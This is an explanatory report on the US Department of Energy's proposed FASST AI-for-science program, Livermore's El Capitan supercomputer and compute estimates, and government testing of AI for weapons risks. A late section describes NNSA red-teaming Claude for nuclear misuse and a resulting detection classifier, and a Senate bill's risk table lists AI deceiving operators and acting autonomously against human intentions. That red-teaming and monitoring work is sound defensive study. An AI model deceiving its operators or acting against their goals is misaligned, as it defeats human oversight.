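# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Department of Energy's FASST AI initiative

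## What FASST proposed in 2024

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a 2024 proposal by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build large AI models for scientific research at its 17 national laboratories, along with the data collections and computers the models need. Congress never passed the bill that would have established FASST, and in November 2025 the Genesis Mission, a new AI-for-science program under President Trump, replaced it. DOE kept some of FASST's aims. Its budget document *FY 2027 Request Narrative ASCR* includes plans to build "frontier models for science and energy" and a platform that joins the department's computers and data.

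### The department, its laboratories and their computers

Besides its work on energy policy, DOE runs 28 large research facilities through its Office of Science, including X-ray and neutron sources. Nearly 34,000 people use them each year, according to *DOE Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) Emerging Computing Technologies* (Pino, 2024). DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Livermore) in California, which designs nuclear weapons and also does research on fusion.

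The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, but its weapons laboratories still have to judge every year whether the warheads are safe and would work. They do this partly by simulation, which is why they own very large computers. According to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2024), Si Hammond of NNSA told DOE's outside advisers on computing in September 2024 that the agency's computer programs combine many kinds of physics in a single model, and that weapons scientists use them both for the annual assessment and to design changes to existing weapons. The graphics processors that run these simulations can also train AI models.

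FASST's planners wanted to train foundation models on the measurements, simulations and papers that DOE's laboratories produce. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The model processes its training data as tokens (small fragments of text or other data), and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

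### From the 2022 workshops to the request for comments

The idea came from the laboratories, which had published a first report on AI for science in 2020. In 2022 several of them, including Livermore, held workshops guided by the Office of Science and NNSA. The resulting report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), says that AI could transform how scientists pose and solve problems, and that DOE is unusually well equipped to develop it. The workshops covered six uses of AI, including robotic experiments, fast substitutes for simulations, the control of complex machinery, and foundation models. By 2024 foundation models had become the core of the program.

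In October 2023 an executive order from President Biden directed DOE to work with industry and universities on foundation models for science, energy and national security. It also gave NNSA the lead on AI risks involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. DOE set up an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies that December to coordinate the work. Deputy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at an AI exposition in Washington on 7 May 2024. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* quotes him describing a model "like ChatGPT for English" that "speaks physics and chemistry".

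A roadmap followed on 16 July. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024) describes the goal as "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". On 12 September the department published a request for information, inviting public comment on data, computing, models, applications, workforce and governance. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry, gave one of the most detailed public answers, replying point by point in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024).

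The comment period closed on 11 November, but in December DOE reopened it until 17 February 2025, four weeks after the Biden administration left office. DOE's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) gives "overwhelming public interest" as the reason. The web address in that notice now leads to DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?*, a general page that does not contain the name FASST.

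### The planners' argument and its scale

Rick Stevens, who heads computing at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and was one of FASST's architects, gave the fullest account of the plan to the same advisory committee in late May 2024. Stevens, in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, the slides for that talk, argued that American companies led the world in commercial AI while the government underinvested in AI that was neither commercial nor military. Washington, in this view, had concentrated on limiting the risks of AI and neglected the advantages it could gain from the technology. The slides also contain a schedule:

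| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. AI exaflops measure the low-precision arithmetic typical of AI training, so they are easier to reach than the exaflops in supercomputer rankings, which measure 64-bit arithmetic.

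Computers on this scale are needed because training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, according to a rule of thumb in the slides. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (the amount Stevens gave for GPT-4 and for Meta's Llama 3), would need 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹², or 9 × 10²⁵, operations. A machine that sustains 10 AI exaflops would finish in a little over 100 days. Stevens wanted about ten frontier models a year. Training ten models of this size would occupy nearly three such machines full time, not counting the computing needed to use the models.

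Stevens told the committee that FASST could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers (machines that reach at least one exaflop), according to *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. Stevens also estimated that each model would occupy about 100 people and that DOE would have to hire some 2,000.

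The plan was still unsettled. Stevens called it a "sketch", and some of its figures conflict. The schedule ends with 20,000 active users, while FYI reported a system for "something like 200,000" researchers a day. The schedule covers five years, but *The Decade Ahead*, a conference abstract by Stevens, describes a ten-year program. *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, his later slide deck from September, adds the Senate bill but no new timetable.

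### The four pillars

DOE divided FASST into four pillars, the first of which was data. In its request for information, the department described itself as the leading generator of scientific data, thanks to its particle accelerators, light sources, neutron sources and genomics facilities. Staff would collect and clean hundreds of petabytes of this data, convert it into tokens, and put the results into a repository of "AI-ready" data for government, industry and scientists. The repository would include classified data.

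Stevens's target was 1,000 trillion tokens in five years, which by his figures was more than sixty times what GPT-4 was trained on. Of the fifteen fields he listed, materials gets 60 trillion tokens and computer science gets 3 trillion. Five fields get exactly 100 trillion each and the total is exactly 1,000 trillion, so Stevens probably divided up a round number rather than counting the data the laboratories held. He also warned in the slides that slow data preparation would hold back everything else. SIIA (2024), the trade association of the software and information industry, gave reasons to expect delay: DOE's facilities manage data in different ways, lack common tools for sharing it, and must work around security rules.

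DOE could build on its existing machines, which its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) called "the world's two fastest public supercomputers", and on its experience designing chips and software with manufacturers. FASST would add separate machines for AI so that model training did not crowd out ordinary simulation. Stevens planned training computers at a few sites and thousands of servers at about ten other sites to run the finished models. The long-range goal was 1,000 AI exaflops on 100 megawatts. Laboratory scientists would be the main users. DOE already gave outside researchers and companies time on its supercomputers, though, and asked in the request how to reach smaller firms.

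The third pillar, which DOE called "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", was the most ambitious. Stevens listed eleven candidate models, each for a field in which DOE works, including materials and chemistry, biology, particle physics, the electric grid and nuclear security. One of them, a "knowledge integration" model, would draw on the scientific literature, form hypotheses and coordinate the other ten. The plan separated models for open science from models for national security, which would learn from classified data. The pillar also included testing AI for weapons risks.

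In the last step, teams would build applications by adapting the models to hundreds or thousands of specific jobs, from code translation to reactor control, for DOE programs and partners in universities, industry and other agencies. Stevens advised the teams to start immediately with openly available models and replace them as better ones appeared.

The planners expected the parts to work together on problems such as finding a new battery material. Some of the data already exists in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated material properties. Researchers used it to train MACE-MP-0, a model of how atoms interact, which Stevens presented as a foundation model for chemistry. A battery scientist would specify the wanted properties, such as high capacity with little lithium, and a materials model would propose compounds likely to have them, an approach called inverse design. Fast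 approximations of supercomputer simulations would screen out the poor candidates. A model would then write the protocol for a robotic laboratory, where robots would make and measure the remaining compounds. The measurements would go back into the repository for the next round of training.

In 2024 DOE had one result of roughly this kind to cite, a battery material developed with Microsoft that uses 70 percent less lithium. Axios described it as a proof of concept. The result is decent evidence that AI can speed up the search for materials, but weaker evidence that DOE had to train its own foundation models, since its partner was a commercial AI company.

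### Why the government should pay

DOE's main argument was that companies would neglect this work. Helena Fu, who directed the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would take on problems "that the private sector won't be investing in or can't invest in". According to AIP's FYI, Stevens said the planners had spoken to the AI companies and found them interested, but "they can't afford to do it".

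The claim about affordability is hard to believe if taken literally. Lockwood pointed out that four customers accounted for almost half of the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue in a recent quarter, and that each bought more than DOE's computing programs could. A better argument is that firms may pass over basic science and energy research that brings little short-term profit. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, gave this reason for supporting FASST in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024). SIIA, whose members are themselves companies, agreed that the market had underdeveloped science-oriented foundation models.

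The other argument was that officials who want to regulate AI need to understand it without relying on the companies they regulate. Stevens proposed DOE as a "trusted neutral party" that could supply the expertise, and Public Knowledge also wanted the government to be able to check AI models independently. This argument holds even if companies do turn to science. But it supports a smaller program, because skilled evaluators need access to strong models and computers but do not obviously need a dozen new foundation models a year.

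### Doubts and replies

Critics complained first about the vocabulary. In a short note on the four pillars, Lockwood added "whatever that means" after "AI-ready". In the longer response, Lockwood raised a more serious problem with "foundation model". DOE's experts talked about models with trillions of parameters, but cited as proof of success scientific models with a few billion that train in a couple of hours. Lockwood asked the department to choose between the two kinds of model, because they have little in common and need different budgets and partners. Stevens's May slides do have this weakness. They use GPT-4, listed at 1.8 trillion parameters, to define foundation models, and then present specialized models such as MACE-MP-0 as the scientific version. DOE also asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how foundation models could complement traditional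 supercomputing (Wladawsky-Berger 2026).

The larger worry was overlap with industry. Lockwood argued that if DOE meant trillion-parameter models, companies were already building them at scales the department couldn't match, and that a larger general model usually outperforms a smaller one tuned to a field. Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 54 days. DOE's Frontier supercomputer would have needed three to six months to do the same, with all other science on the machine suspended. Lockwood proposed using commercial models to generate training data for small scientific models, which DOE could train on its own computers. SIIA thought FASST's scale would be "impossible" without commercial cloud computing, though some of its members would profit if DOE accepted that conclusion.

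Fu had given a partial reply in September, when she told the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee that industry's models were getting better at scientific reasoning. There would always be a need for new kinds of scientific data, she said, and DOE had the facilities and the people to produce them. That is a good defense of the data pillar, but it doesn't explain why DOE should train frontier models. By January 2025, some at the laboratories had moved toward Lockwood's position. In *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*, a talk at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Hoisie (2025) outlined a "FASST 2.0" in which DOE scientists would get first-class access to leading AI models and test commercial systems on DOE's problems before the department decided where to invest.

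Lockwood also doubted that DOE could keep up. DOE had asked for bids on Frontier in 2018, and the machine entered the world rankings in June 2022. By contrast, xAI and NVIDIA had taken an exascale system from first rack to first job in under three weeks. Some of DOE's delay came from habits that Lockwood wanted it to drop, such as assuming that science always needs 64-bit arithmetic, even though AI chips favor 16 bits or fewer. NNSA is less free than a company to lower precision. Hammond told the advisory committee that lower precision was difficult in many cases and that the agency could not quickly change software it had fully validated, although it wanted to use mixed precision where possible.

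Respondents disagreed about who should have access to the models. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted FASST's models and data to be public by default. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) proposed making openness depend on safety test results. Classified models raised a concern about theft, and Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies warned in Axios that a model trained on secret data could give an adversary "a single point of attack". DOE's separation of open from classified models partly addresses both concerns, but a model trained only on unclassified biology or chemistry could still help someone build a weapon.

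DOE requested $455 million for AI in fiscal year 2025, which Kaushik called a starting point for an effort that would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. The executive order gave the department a mandate but no new funds, and Stevens offered the advisory committee no cost estimate. Fu told the same committee in September that her office "currently has no budget". Asked how the public comments related to funding for FASST, she said they would inform the department's scenario planning. Lockwood, writing in November, could give no schedule for the initiative "because it is not funded".

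## Livermore's case for FASST, and El Capitan

Livermore's director, Kim Budil, attended the Washington exposition where Turk announced FASST in May 2024, as did Fu and the head of NNSA, according to a Livermore news item. Most of Livermore's public argument for the program came from Brian Spears, a fusion physicist who directed its AI Innovation Incubator (AI3). Livermore had set up the incubator in 2021 to handle AI strategy and industry partnerships. *Brian Spears PhD*, a biography from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists his later post as technical director of the Genesis Mission.

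### Spears's account of the program

Spears spoke about FASST mainly on podcasts and to other scientists. A July interview on Eye on A.I. (2024) included a segment on the program. *Frontier AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST)* (Spears, 2024), an October talk to plasma physicists in Atlanta, applied the idea to fusion. Fusion researchers collect data from many lasers, instruments and target workshops, and these data are hard to fit together. Spears wanted AI to combine them, and to pair automated laboratories with "digital twins", computer models that run alongside the physical equipment.

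*Brian Spears and Pamela Isom*, a 2024 interview on the podcast AI or Not, gives the fullest version of Livermore's case. Spears described the same four pillars as DOE and imagined about a dozen very large models, each for one discipline. He said DOE would need at least 1,000 more people, perhaps 2,000, and several large new GPU machines. These numbers are close to Stevens's, so they probably come from the same planning rather than a separate Livermore estimate. Isom, who had worked at DOE and introduced Spears as a friend, did not press him on the numbers.

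AI3's role was to bring in companies. Spears said that industry had AI capabilities DOE would not try to reproduce, and that Livermore would offer hard scientific problems in exchange for access to those capabilities. AI3 had an open call for partners, and Spears had already met AI software and hardware companies to discuss what a joint effort might involve. Livermore researchers worked with Meta to create the world's largest open dataset of atomistic polymer chemistry, according to LLNL's *Topic* page on machine learning. Spears said Livermore shares its models and data by default but withholds anything that could help someone build a weapon.

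If DOE should not copy what companies do well, it needs a reason to train a dozen frontier-scale models itself. Spears's reason was that the models would specialize in the sciences, where DOE has data and experts that companies lack. His main evidence that this could work came from fusion.

### The ignition forecast

Livermore's National Ignition Facility fires the world's largest laser at a small pellet of fusion fuel to achieve ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivers to it. In OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), the record of an event at the company's headquarters, Spears, who led the program's modeling, recalled 18 years without ignition. A shot in December 2022 achieved it.

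Before that shot, an AI model built by Spears's team predicted a better than even chance of ignition. Its estimates for previous experiments had been 5 percent, 3 percent or almost zero. To build the model, the team had run hundreds of thousands of simulations, which can cover a huge number of possible shots but rely on approximations of the physics. They combined these with data from dozens of experiments, which show what really happens but are expensive, and trained the model on both. They ran more simulations where there were gaps. Spears told Isom that the simulations and the experiments had each hinted at ignition, but that the picture became clear only when the model combined them.

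The forecast is impressive, though less so than it first sounds. One shot cannot show whether a forecast of "better than even" was right, because it allows for either result. The contrast with the earlier low figures is more persuasive, and Spears said the model was also right about the next half dozen repeats. But the team needed six to eight years to make its AI models good enough, so it probably calculated some of the low figures for the previous decade after the results were known. It is also easier to predict that a shot will ignite once a similar one has.

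The ignition model was also very different from the models FASST proposed. It was built to answer one question about one facility. Livermore already owned the simulation code, could check the forecast with a laser shot, and employed physicists who understood both. Lockwood distinguished trillion-parameter models from small scientific ones, and the ignition model is much closer to the small ones. Spears's other examples were similarly specific, such as a Livermore project that redesigned COVID antibodies to work against variants that had not yet emerged.

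The model's success is good evidence for FASST's data pillar, since it depended on combining simulations and measurements, but weak evidence that a single model for all of chemistry or materials science would be worth its cost. It does support Spears's request for staff, since he said that most of the work had gone into converting data, connecting software and checking results.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

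The simulations need very large computers, and in 2024 Livermore was installing the largest in the world, El Capitan. It cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with AMD processors. When it debuted that November, it had 44,544 of AMD's MI300A chips, four to a node, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer with 1.7 exaflops*.

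An MI300A combines 24 ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor, and both use the same 128 gigabytes of memory. Most supercomputers keep the two kinds of processor apart and spend time copying data between them. The shared memory helps a program that alternates between simulation and AI, because both parts can work on the same data without copying it.

LLNL (2024) gave El Capitan's theoretical peak as 2.79 exaflops. The machine's measured speed was 1.742 exaflops on High Performance Linpack, the test used for the Top500 ranking, in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The run took an hour and three quarters, according to Lockwood's technical notes on *El Capitan*. Livermore has since enlarged the machine to 46,080 chips and a peak of 2.89 exaflops, according to LLNL's hardware page. Its Linpack score rose to 1.809 exaflops, but TOP500's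 *Highlights* (2026) reported that it lost first place in June 2026 to LineShine, a computer in Shenzhen, China, that reached 2.198 exaflops. El Capitan was second in the November ranking, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

El Capitan is used mainly for classified work. NNSA bought it through a simulation program that dates from 1995, and wants it for weapons simulations at resolutions earlier machines could not reach (NNSA, 2024). Scientists outside the weapons program use Tuolumne, a companion machine of the same design with 4,608 chips and a tenth of El Capitan's power. Tuolumne's unclassified work includes climate modeling, drug discovery and earthquake research, according to Computer Weekly.

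Spears told Isom that El Capitan was excellent for both AI and simulation, but he did not propose to train FASST's models on it. He saw it as a starting point and a source of data. El Capitan would run the high-precision simulations, and the models would be trained on the results using new machines designed for low-precision arithmetic. The ignition model had required the same division of work on a smaller scale.

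### How long El Capitan would need to train a large model

By the author's calculation, training one large model would occupy all of El Capitan for about three months, which shows why Spears wanted separate machines. The model in this example has a trillion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb in Stevens's slides, this takes 6 × 10¹² × 20 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. AMD gives the MI300A a peak of 980.6 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other. At an assumed 35 percent of peak, El Capitan's 44,544 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finish in 7.9 million seconds, or 91 days.

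| Hardware | Chips | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, November 2024 | 44,544 | 91 days |
| Tuolumne | 4,608 | 2.4 years |
| Meta's purchases for 2024 | 600,000 (GPU equivalents) | 7 days |

The assumption of 35 percent is reasonable. Ferreira reports in *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* that El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on a benchmark that mixes high and low precision, which is 38 percent of the peak that AMD's figure implies for the whole machine. LLNL's hardware page lists a much lower 16-bit peak of 18.2 exaflops, and with that figure the training would take seven months. But that would mean El Capitan ran the benchmark at about 92 percent of its peak, which is hard to believe, so AMD's figure is probably the better one to use. Both estimates leave out failed runs and the smaller experiments that precede a full training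 run.

NNSA could train one model in three months if it were willing to stop all other work on its most important computer. Training a dozen such models, as Spears imagined, would take three years. NNSA could hardly suspend its weapons simulations for that long, and Tuolumne is far too small to train the models instead.

The figure for Meta comes from Spears, who told Isom that the company had bought the equivalent of 600,000 GPUs for 2024. The table assumes that each is about as fast as an MI300A and that all of them work on one model. These assumptions exaggerate what Meta could do, but the purchase was still more than thirteen times the size of El Capitan. Spears put the cost of the purchase at $10 billion to $15 billion, about the price of an aircraft carrier, and said that nobody in the government was working at that scale. Livermore's annual budget is a little over $3.25 billion.

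The gap has grown since. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity now equals more than 15 million NVIDIA H100 chips, according to a Chinese report on the November ranking, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). El Capitan's MI300A chips have a similar peak speed to the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the machine equals about 0.3 percent of that total.

Spears argued that Meta's purchases were a reason for DOE to build, because the department had to understand what AI on that scale could do, including the threats it could pose, and could not do so from far behind. The same numbers could equally support leaving the largest models to companies. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a study DOE had requested, said the department would be "hard pressed" to match industry's scale but should still develop its own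 foundation models, because private interests would not meet all of the government's needs. That is a reasonable case for models in neglected or classified fields, which could be much smaller than the one in the calculation.

### Would the first country keep its lead?

Spears also urged speed because, he told Isom, the nation slightly ahead in AI was likely to "take off quickly and be forever ahead". In his view, the United States would gain a permanent or at least long-lasting economic and scientific advantage if it pulled ahead first, but China would probably gain that advantage if the United States held back.

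Spears did not explain in the interview why a small lead should last. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, offered an explanation in June 2026 at a discussion with Budil that Spears helped moderate. In the transcript, OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), Mason describes science as a feedback machine in which breakthroughs produce better tools, which then produce more breakthroughs. He argues that small differences therefore compound, as the West's technological lead over the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. He was thinking of an advantage that shows after twenty years rather than five.

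Compounding alone does not produce the result Spears described. If two countries improve exponentially at the same rate and one starts nine months earlier, the other stays nine months behind. For the lead to grow, being ahead must make the leader improve faster, and the follower must be unable to copy or rediscover what the leader has found.

So far there is little sign of a runaway lead. The best American and Chinese AI models are now only a few months apart. In supercomputing, El Capitan held first place for about nineteen months before LineShine overtook it. American export controls had cut the Shenzhen center off from American GPUs, and its engineers built LineShine to work without any. But Linpack, the benchmark used for the ranking, is a poor measure of AI computing, where the American position is stronger. Epoch AI estimates, according to 翁, that five American cloud companies controlled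 about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

A defender of Spears could answer that the takeoff has not begun, and that a few months will matter enormously when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. That may prove right, but it would be a weak argument for FASST in particular. Companies hold most of the American lead, and training scientific models at national laboratories would have added little to it. The stronger argument for FASST was that it would help the government use that lead.

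### What Livermore has done since

Livermore soon used El Capitan as the data source that Spears had described. Before the machine moved to classified work, a team from the laboratory and AMD ran ElMerFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. LLNL's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) reported that ElMerFold produced more than 41 million predicted structures on El Capitan and Tuolumne. The predictions serve as training data for OpenFold3, an open alternative to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

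The method is distillation, in which one trained model produces examples for another to learn from. Laboratory experiments have not determined enough protein structures to train a modern model, and AlphaFold's terms forbid using its output for this. According to LLNL, the team made the existing prediction software 17 times faster, mainly by adapting it to the MI300A and keeping data close to the processors. The heavy load also exposed hardware bottlenecks in El Capitan, and fixing them helped the weapons programs. The project is a good example of what a DOE supercomputer can contribute to AI without training a frontier model. A similar run today would have to fit on Tuolumne or interrupt classified work on El Capitan.

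Livermore has also come to rely on commercial models. At the OpenAI event in December 2025, Spears said he had first tested o1, an early model that reasons through a problem before it answers, about a year earlier. He asked how a steel bar would respond to a pressure of one megabar, about a million times atmospheric pressure, and then made the problem harder step by step. The model wrote down the equations for the full three-dimensional case and recommended Livermore's fusion simulation code, Hydra, though it had no way to run it. Hydra is export-controlled and had taken Spears three years to learn.

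By the time of the event, Spears was using a newer OpenAI model for research. He wanted to know how the density of fusion fuel should change between a hot, burning region and the cold fuel around it so that the burn spreads. One early plot showed only noise, another set of results never changed, and in a later attempt all the fuel exploded at once. Spears kept correcting the model until they had a map of the best density profiles. The model's output described the result as "toy but useful", and Spears agreed that it was a starting point for computationally demanding simulations. The work took a few hours, and he said it would have taken months without the model.

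Spears was speaking as OpenAI's guest and partner, and this is one scientist's account of one problem. But it favors Lockwood's view that general commercial models would serve science well, since the model could do useful fusion physics without a DOE program to train it. DOE supplied the physicist who could recognize the wrong answers and the simulation code that would check the right one.

The laboratory now builds such models into its own tools. LLNL describes a team of AI agents that install programs on its supercomputers, fix errors and test how well the programs run on more nodes, while people approve the important decisions.

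At the June 2026 discussion, Budil described the leading AI companies as peer institutions and said working with them was more like an academic partnership than buying a service. She thought the government's rules on conflicts of interest and fair access were poorly suited to such partnerships, and she wanted staff to move back and forth between the companies and the laboratories. She said Livermore was changing fast, but "it's still too slow", and its scientists were well ahead of the people who carry out the weapons work, for whom mistakes have serious consequences. Security rules slow the change further. When the laboratory buys smart equipment for classified areas, it has to remove the parts that communicate, and sometimes it cannot get the data off the machine at all.

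## Testing AI for security risks

Secrecy slows Livermore's own use of AI, but it was also DOE's best reason for wanting to test AI models built by others. FASST's third pillar included checking whether AI models could help someone build a weapon. A company cannot do this alone for nuclear weapons, because its staff can ask a model how a warhead works but can't tell whether the answer is right. NNSA's specialists can, but much of what they know is classified, so they can't give the company a set of correct answers to check against. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it brought in NNSA in April 2024 because nuclear information is sensitive.

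The argument is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because much of the relevant science is in open journals and outside experts can judge it. Even so, DOE signed an agreement in 2024 with the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), home of the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, partly to develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks. The agreement let DOE's laboratories lend the institute their experts and equipment, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

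### What the 2023 executive order required

Section 4.1(b) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave DOE a formal duty to evaluate AI for security risks. The Secretary of Energy had 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan a set of tools for evaluating AI models and testbeds in which to use them. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, required tools for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and for threats to nonproliferation, critical infrastructure and energy security. The tools also had to work on the somewhat stronger models that developers would probably build next. DOE also had to develop guardrails against these threats, but it had to carry out the plan only as far as "available appropriations" allowed.

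The order did not authorize DOE to examine companies' models. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The trillion-parameter model in the El Capitan calculation, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would have been just over this threshold.

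Under an October 2024 National Security Memorandum, NNSA would lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, and DOE would help coordinate work on chemical, biological and other threats, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. This ended the requirements that DOE build the tools and that Commerce collect the reports. NNSA's nuclear work continued. The revocation affected it less because the memorandum was a separate document and Anthropic had volunteered its models.

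### The risk program in the Senate bill

The DOE AI Act, the 2024 bill that would have established FASST, would have given DOE a similar duty by law. Section 4(c) of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) told the Secretary of Energy to run a program to "evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI. The Secretary would consult the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the intelligence agencies. The program's one specified product was a taxonomy, which had to include at least nine risks:

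| Group | Risks listed in section 4(c) |
|---|---|
| Secrets | Producing information at a given classification level; helping to produce nuclear weapons information |
| Attacks | Helping to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, infrastructure or energy threats; helping with malware and other cyberattacks |
| Public trust | Undermining trust in AI or in national security |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators or acting against their goals; acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions |
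| Weaknesses of the AI itself | Being open to data compromise by hackers; being open to other emerging or unforeseen risks |

The Senate's energy committee added the last two of the nine items when it revised the bill. They fit awkwardly because the bill introduces all nine as "abilities" of AI, and being easy to hack is not really an ability. But the first addition filled a gap. The original list covered only what an AI system might do to others, not what an intruder might do to the system, and FASST would have trained models on classified data.

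DOE's special knowledge covers only some of the risks on the list. Its weapons scientists are the right people to judge whether a model has produced nuclear secrets. Researchers do not usually need a security clearance to study deception or unwanted autonomy, and companies and universities were already working on both.

The bill also did not specify a test, a score above which a model would count as dangerous, or a deadline for the taxonomy. It would not have given DOE the power to inspect a private model or delay its release, so DOE could have reduced the risks of commercial AI only as far as companies agreed to cooperate.

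Read literally, the bill requires DOE to build dangerous AI models. It orders the department to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models", and under its definition a foundation model must perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A harmless model of battery materials would not count. The definition repeats the executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" almost word for word, but drops "dual-use". The requirement was probably a drafting accident, but it shows how closely the bill follows the order.

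### How NNSA tested Claude

NNSA's work with Anthropic began with red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system do what it should not. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tested whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The setting let the specialists use what they knew without revealing it to the company.

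After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

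Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations from the government, so it checked the classifier with artificial prompts, which it generated using examples from NNSA. It made more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

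In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning, which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a set of about 300. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 percent of harmless conversations would still have a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion.

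When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing nuclear weapons, which were in the news because of events in the Middle East. Even a low rate of false alarms matters because real attempts at misuse are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. But if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic handles this with a second tool that reviews flagged conversations together, which correctly recognized the Middle East discussions as harmless.

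It is harder to know what the classifier misses. It caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts. Someone who wanted to hide a weapons project would be more careful. Anthropic also described the classifier as experimental and used it on only some of Claude's traffic.

The classifier measures what people ask a model. Only the red-teaming tested what a model can do, and Anthropic's account includes no results from it. Outsiders can therefore roughly judge the classifier but have to trust NNSA and Anthropic about the danger it guards against.

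Still, the project is good evidence for DOE's claim that companies need its help with nuclear risks. But NNSA started the work before DOE announced FASST and did it without new foundation models, so such testing does not need a program as large as FASST.

### Livermore's part

Livermore was well placed to help with such tests, but little about its role is public. In spring 2024 it held a workshop on AI safety with the University of California. People from universities, companies and DOE's laboratories met to align their strategies for safe AI, according to the University of California Livermore Collaboration Center (2024), which hosted the event.

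Livermore's published research is mostly about a different danger, that an AI system will fail the people who rely on it. LLNL describes many of its uses of AI as "high regret" because a wrong decision could endanger people or cost a great deal. The data may be noisy, biased or altered by an attacker. Livermore's researchers look for mathematical guarantees that a model will remain accurate and protect privacy under these conditions. They had two papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one on how likely models are to be inaccurate and one on their robustness. This research is useful to a laboratory that now relies on commercial models, and it is relevant to the risk of compromised data raised in the bill. It does not help much in judging whether a model could teach an outsider to make a weapon.

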